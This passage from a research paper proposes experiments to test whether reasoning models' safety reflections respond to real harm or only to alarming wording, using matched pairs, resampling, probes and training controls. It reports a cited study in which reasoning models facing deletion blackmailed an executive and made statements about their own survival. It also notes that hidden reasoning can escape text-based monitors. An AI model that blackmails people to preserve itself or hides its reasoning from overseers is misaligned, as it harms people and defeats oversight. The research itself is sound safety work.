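The first test uses pairs of partial answers that contain the same alarming words but would help someone do different things. In an invented pair, one explains how to put spyware on a partner's phone without her noticing, and the other explains how to find spyware that a partner has put on your phone without your noticing. The researcher has the model continue each text many times and counts how often a reflection appears in the next few sentences. Reflections should be much more common after the first text if they depend on harm, and about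 equally common after both if they depend on wording.

Suppose a researcher tests 100 partial answers of each of three kinds, with these invented results:

| Partial answers | Reflections per 100 | z |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 1.28 |
| Harmless, with the same alarming words | 60 | 0.25 |
| Harmless, with ordinary words | 5 | −1.64 |

The measure of sensitivity, d', is the difference between two z values. It is about 2.9 when harmful answers are compared with ordinary harmless ones, but about 1.0 when they are compared with harmless answers that use the same alarming words. The two harmless groups differ in wording but not in harm, so the 1.9 difference, about two thirds of the apparent sensitivity, was sensitivity to wording. The remaining 1.0 is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.4.

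The difference matters to anyone who uses reflections as a warning. If one in ten answers is harmful and the rest are ordinary, two thirds of the reflections appear on harmful answers. If the harmless answers contain alarming words, as they might on a computer security site, only 14% do.

A fourth group, harmful answers in bland language, would show how much harm the model misses. If wording and harm contribute independently to z, this model would reflect on only about 27% of these answers.

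Existing benchmarks supply requests for this test, but researchers would have to write the partial answers themselves. XSTest includes harmful prompts that contrast with its harmless ones, and Ri and colleagues drew more harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from PHTest and ORFuzzSet. The four models in their study show a similar drop in sensitivity from plain to misleading requests when deciding whether to refuse.

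The texts in a pair can still differ in more than harm. The harmless text might be friendlier or contain more words about protection. If a simple classifier trained on word counts can sort new pairs, the matching has failed. The model also didn't write the partial answers. Small models trained to catch planted arithmetic errors did much worse at catching their own errors, so the test should also include harmful text that the model produced itself.

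### Raising the risk by degrees

A model might distinguish clearly harmful text from harmless text but miss the degrees of harm in between. To test this, researchers could write five versions of each partial answer. For the spyware example, these could range from a description of the law on monitoring phones to complete instructions for hiding the program from its victim. People who have not seen the model's continuations would rate how much harm each version could do.

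The analysis has to separate harm from the cues that usually come with it. If p is the chance of a reflection, a simple model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × harm + c × cues

where "cues" could be the number of alarming words. If reflections track risk, b should be clearly positive. If they follow wording, b should be near zero and c positive. The rise in p doesn't have to be smooth, because a model with a firm threshold might never reflect on the first three levels and always reflect on the last two.

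The main danger is that riskier texts also tend to be longer and more detailed. REFLECTOR's reflection rate has the same problem, because it rose as the researchers lengthened the prompt by adding harmful examples. A model trained with RAPO could also look sensitive to graded risk when it is responding to length or complexity. The five versions should have the same length and level of detail, or the analysis should control for both.

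### Moving the harmful step

A reflection that responds to a harmful step should move when the step moves. Researchers could take a ten-step answer with one harmful step, put that step third, fifth, seventh or ninth, and record where the model first reflects. They would then fit

position of reflection = a + b × position of harmful step

A slope b of 1 means the reflection follows the harmful step at a constant distance. A slope of 0 means the model reflects at a habitual point, such as near the start, wherever the harm is. Continuations with no reflection have no reflection position, so they need a separate count.

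A careful model can also have a slope of 0 if the request is obviously harmful, because it may object before it reaches any harmful step. The request should therefore look harmless, or stay the same while only the answer changes.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a method in *Thought Branches* that could help here. They gave multiple-choice questions to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and included a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They then copied parts of the model's reasoning under the same question without the hint and let the model continue. Across 40 questions, the model became more likely to choose the hinted answer as the copied part got longer, so the reasoning evidently carried the bias even without the hint. Researchers could similarly place a partial answer to a harmful request under a harmless request, so that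 only the partial answer could trigger a reflection.

The hint also made the word "Wait" 30% less common, although the hint didn't appear in the copied reasoning. A prompt can therefore change how readily a model reflects without being mentioned in its reasoning, which is another reason to hold the request constant. A harmful passage may also look out of place under a harmless request, and the model might object to that mismatch rather than to the harm. An equally out-of-place but harmless passage would control for this.

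### Removing or replacing the reflection

A reflection can appear in the right place and still have no effect. Measuring its effect requires sampling what the model writes with and without it.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a way to do this for mathematics, using the same 14-billion-parameter model. They chose 10 hard problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. Their procedure for each sentence was as follows:

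1. They kept the text before the sentence and let the model write a new sentence and continue to a final answer, 100 times.
2. They kept the original sentence as well and let the model continue from there, again 100 times.
3. They discarded the runs from step 1 in which the new sentence meant much the same as the original.
4. They compared the final answers in the two sets using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

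For a safety reflection, the last step could simply be the difference in refusal rates, which also shows the direction of the effect.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, had larger effects than calculations or recalled facts. In one example, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first favoured 20, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. Its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, fell over sentences 6 to 12, even though it decided in sentence 12 to recheck. The chance then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it started a different calculation. The new calculation seems to have helped more than the decision to recheck.

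Making the model answer immediately after each sentence did not show that sentence 13 mattered, because the calculation it started had not yet produced a result. The best evidence on safety reflections may have the same problem, since Ri and colleagues apparently sampled final answers without letting the models reason further. They could therefore have counted a reflection as performative even if it led a model to examine a request more closely and refuse several sentences later.

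Deleting a reflection once can also understate its effect, because the model may write it again. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time if it notes a danger anywhere in its reasoning, and 20% of the time if it never does. If a researcher deletes the note but the model writes an equivalent one later in 80% of runs, the refusal rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%, or 76%. Deleting the note therefore lowers the refusal rate by only 14 points, although it would fall by 70 if the model never noted the danger.

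Macar and colleagues address this by resampling again whenever the deleted idea returns. They define an idea's resilience as the number of attempts needed to keep it out, and they measure the idea's effect only in runs where it never comes back. They applied this method to four reasoning models in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that a company is about to wipe it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each model, they studied 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail.

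After a single deletion, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. With the stricter measure, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as more important. The models' most dramatic statements, those about their own survival, were among the least important, at least in this scenario. They disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the outcome, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003.

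The stricter measure may instead overstate the effect of removing a concern. In runs where the concern never returns, the model may have already turned toward a different decision for some other reason. Researchers should therefore also report the result of a single deletion.

Replacing a reflection raises a different problem, because the model may disregard text it did not write. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or a wish to pause into reasoning about blackmail and whistleblowing. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of thought mostly had little effect on the final decision, and the model often ignored or overrode them. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour.

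Defences such as SafeRemind insert ready-made sentences, so their results are weak evidence about reflections that a model writes itself. But a model's own sentence may contain more than a reflection. For example, "This could hurt him, so I will write to the board instead" contains both a concern and a new plan, and the plan may be what changes the outcome.

A reflection can have a large effect on refusals without tracking risk. For example, it might raise the refusal rate by 40 points after both harmful and harmless partial answers. The resampling should therefore use the matched pairs from the first test. If reflections track harm, removing them should make the model give harmful help more often after the harmful partial answers and change little after the harmless ones. If they only imitate checking, removing them should have little effect in either case, or a similar effect in both.

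The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so 100 runs from each sentence would take about 14,400 runs per solution. Testing only the reflections would take far fewer. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* found that probes on hidden states can predict which sentences are important, which could help researchers choose where to resample. Researchers would still have to confirm those predictions by resampling.

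### Reading and patching a harm signal

In the fifth test, the researchers train a probe for harm on some of the matched pairs and test it on the rest. They read the probe's score after each sentence and check whether it rises before the model reflects. They then copy the harm signal from a harmful text into the model's run on its harmless partner.

In the worked example, the model reflects on 60% of harmless texts with alarming words and 90% of harmful ones. If copying the signal from harmful texts to harmless ones raised the harmless rate to 81%, it would close 70% of the gap, which would be strong evidence that the signal triggers reflection. Removing the signal from harmful texts should also lower their rate. If neither change moves the rate as expected, the reflections must depend on something else. In that case, a probe that sorts the pairs correctly would suggest that the model contains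 the signal but doesn't use it. Imitation would be the better explanation if the probe fails.

Researchers have run parts of this test. Yong and Bach restored a weakened harm signal in s1.1-7B, which made the model refuse again, but they did not measure reflections. Cheng and colleagues altered a confidence signal and changed how often models backtracked when solving math problems. The full test on matched safety texts has been proposed but not yet run.

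This test can mislead if the copied signal represents an inclination to refuse rather than a judgement of harm, because adding it would then make the model write worried sentences about anything. Yong and Bach found separate directions for harmfulness and willingness to comply, so researchers could change the harmfulness direction while holding the other constant.

The probe itself may have learned to recognise wording. An alternative is to use individual neurons, which need no training on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons in open-weight models generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding a neuron's output to the hidden states also steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did, so the same neuron could be used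 both to detect harmful text and to steer the model. Neurons that beat a keyword search may still be responding to wording, so they should also have to pass the first test.

Another option is to translate hidden states into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to describe a hidden state and the other to reconstruct it from the description alone. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the original states. A researcher can also edit a description, convert the original and edited versions back into hidden states, and use the difference to steer the model. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude Opus 4.6's plan for a rhyme, the model changed its rhyme about half the time.

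The descriptions sometimes include false details, such as a king who isn't in the text, but they usually get the general theme right. This seriously limits their use on matched pairs, because both spyware texts have the same theme and differ only in who is doing what to whom. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so researchers should look for statements of harm that recur across several tokens.

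With these limits, the descriptions are probably good enough to suggest which signal to patch, but the patching has to supply the proof.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December post on Anthropic's research plans, Lindsey (2026) argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's hidden states, because what models write may reveal less and less of their thinking.

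Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model like this may check for harm internally without writing a safety reflection, and tests based only on the text would miss that check.

### Harms that the training left out

If a model has learned to recognise harm in general, it should be able to reflect on kinds of harm that its reflection training did not cover. Researchers could remove every example of one kind, such as financial fraud, train the model on the rest, and test it on matched pairs about fraud. They would then repeat this for each of the other kinds. BSAFE's training data would suit this test because each correction already names the policy that the text violated.

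If reflections track harm, d' on the missing kind should stay close to d' on the familiar ones. If the model has instead learned phrases associated with particular topics, d' should fall toward zero. Hit rates alone would be misleading. Suppose that for familiar harms the model reflects on 90% of harmful texts and 60% of harmless ones, while for fraud, the missing kind, it reflects on 60% and 22%. It catches far less fraud, but d' is about 1.0 in both cases. The model reflects less readily on fraud but is no worse at telling harmful texts from harmless ones.

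It is hard to be sure that a kind of harm is new to a model. Fraud, for example, is discussed at length in pretraining text, and earlier safety training probably covered it too. The test is most convincing on models with published training data, such as OLMo, but even there it can show only that the model didn't learn to recognize the harm from the reflection training. A failed test is also ambiguous, because a model can't flag a danger it hasn't learned to recognize. Asking the model directly about each text would help show whether it failed to recognize the danger or failed to reflect on it.

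### Reflections in random places

The last test uses a control model to find out what a model learns from where reflections appear in its training data. The researchers start with examples in which each reflection follows a harmful passage. They make a second set with the same partial answers, final answers and number of reflections, but put the reflections at random points, including after harmless passages. They then train a copy of the same model on each set.

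If the first model learned to detect harm from the placement of reflections, it should have a higher d' on matched pairs than the control. If each model reflects as often after harmless texts as after harmful ones, the training has taught them only to write reflections. If they also resist attacks equally well, the protection must come from something other than well-placed reflections, such as the refusals in the training data. REFLECTOR would be interesting to test this way because it cuts answers at random steps without using a classifier to check that the text before the cut is harmful.

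The control can fail because its reflections do not fit the text they follow. A sentence that objects to "these instructions for hiding spyware" makes no sense after a paragraph about choosing a phone, and training on many such examples could make the model worse in general. The first model would then score better even if it had learned nothing about harm. Using general wording in both sets, such as "I should check whether this could hurt someone", would reduce the problem.

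Both sets should also come from the same source. If one set contained the model's own reflections and the other GPT-5's, the comparison could not separate the effect of placement from the effect of authorship. Ri and colleagues found that safety training on a model's own reasoning reduced how often it changed sides, including the changes that affected its answer. Training on reasoning from elsewhere also reduced the total, but largely preserved the changes that affected the answer.

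The researchers should also test the original model. If it already detects harm, both trained copies may inherit that ability and have a similar d'. This would mean only that the placement of reflections in the new training data had added nothing to that ability, not that the copies' reflections are imitation.
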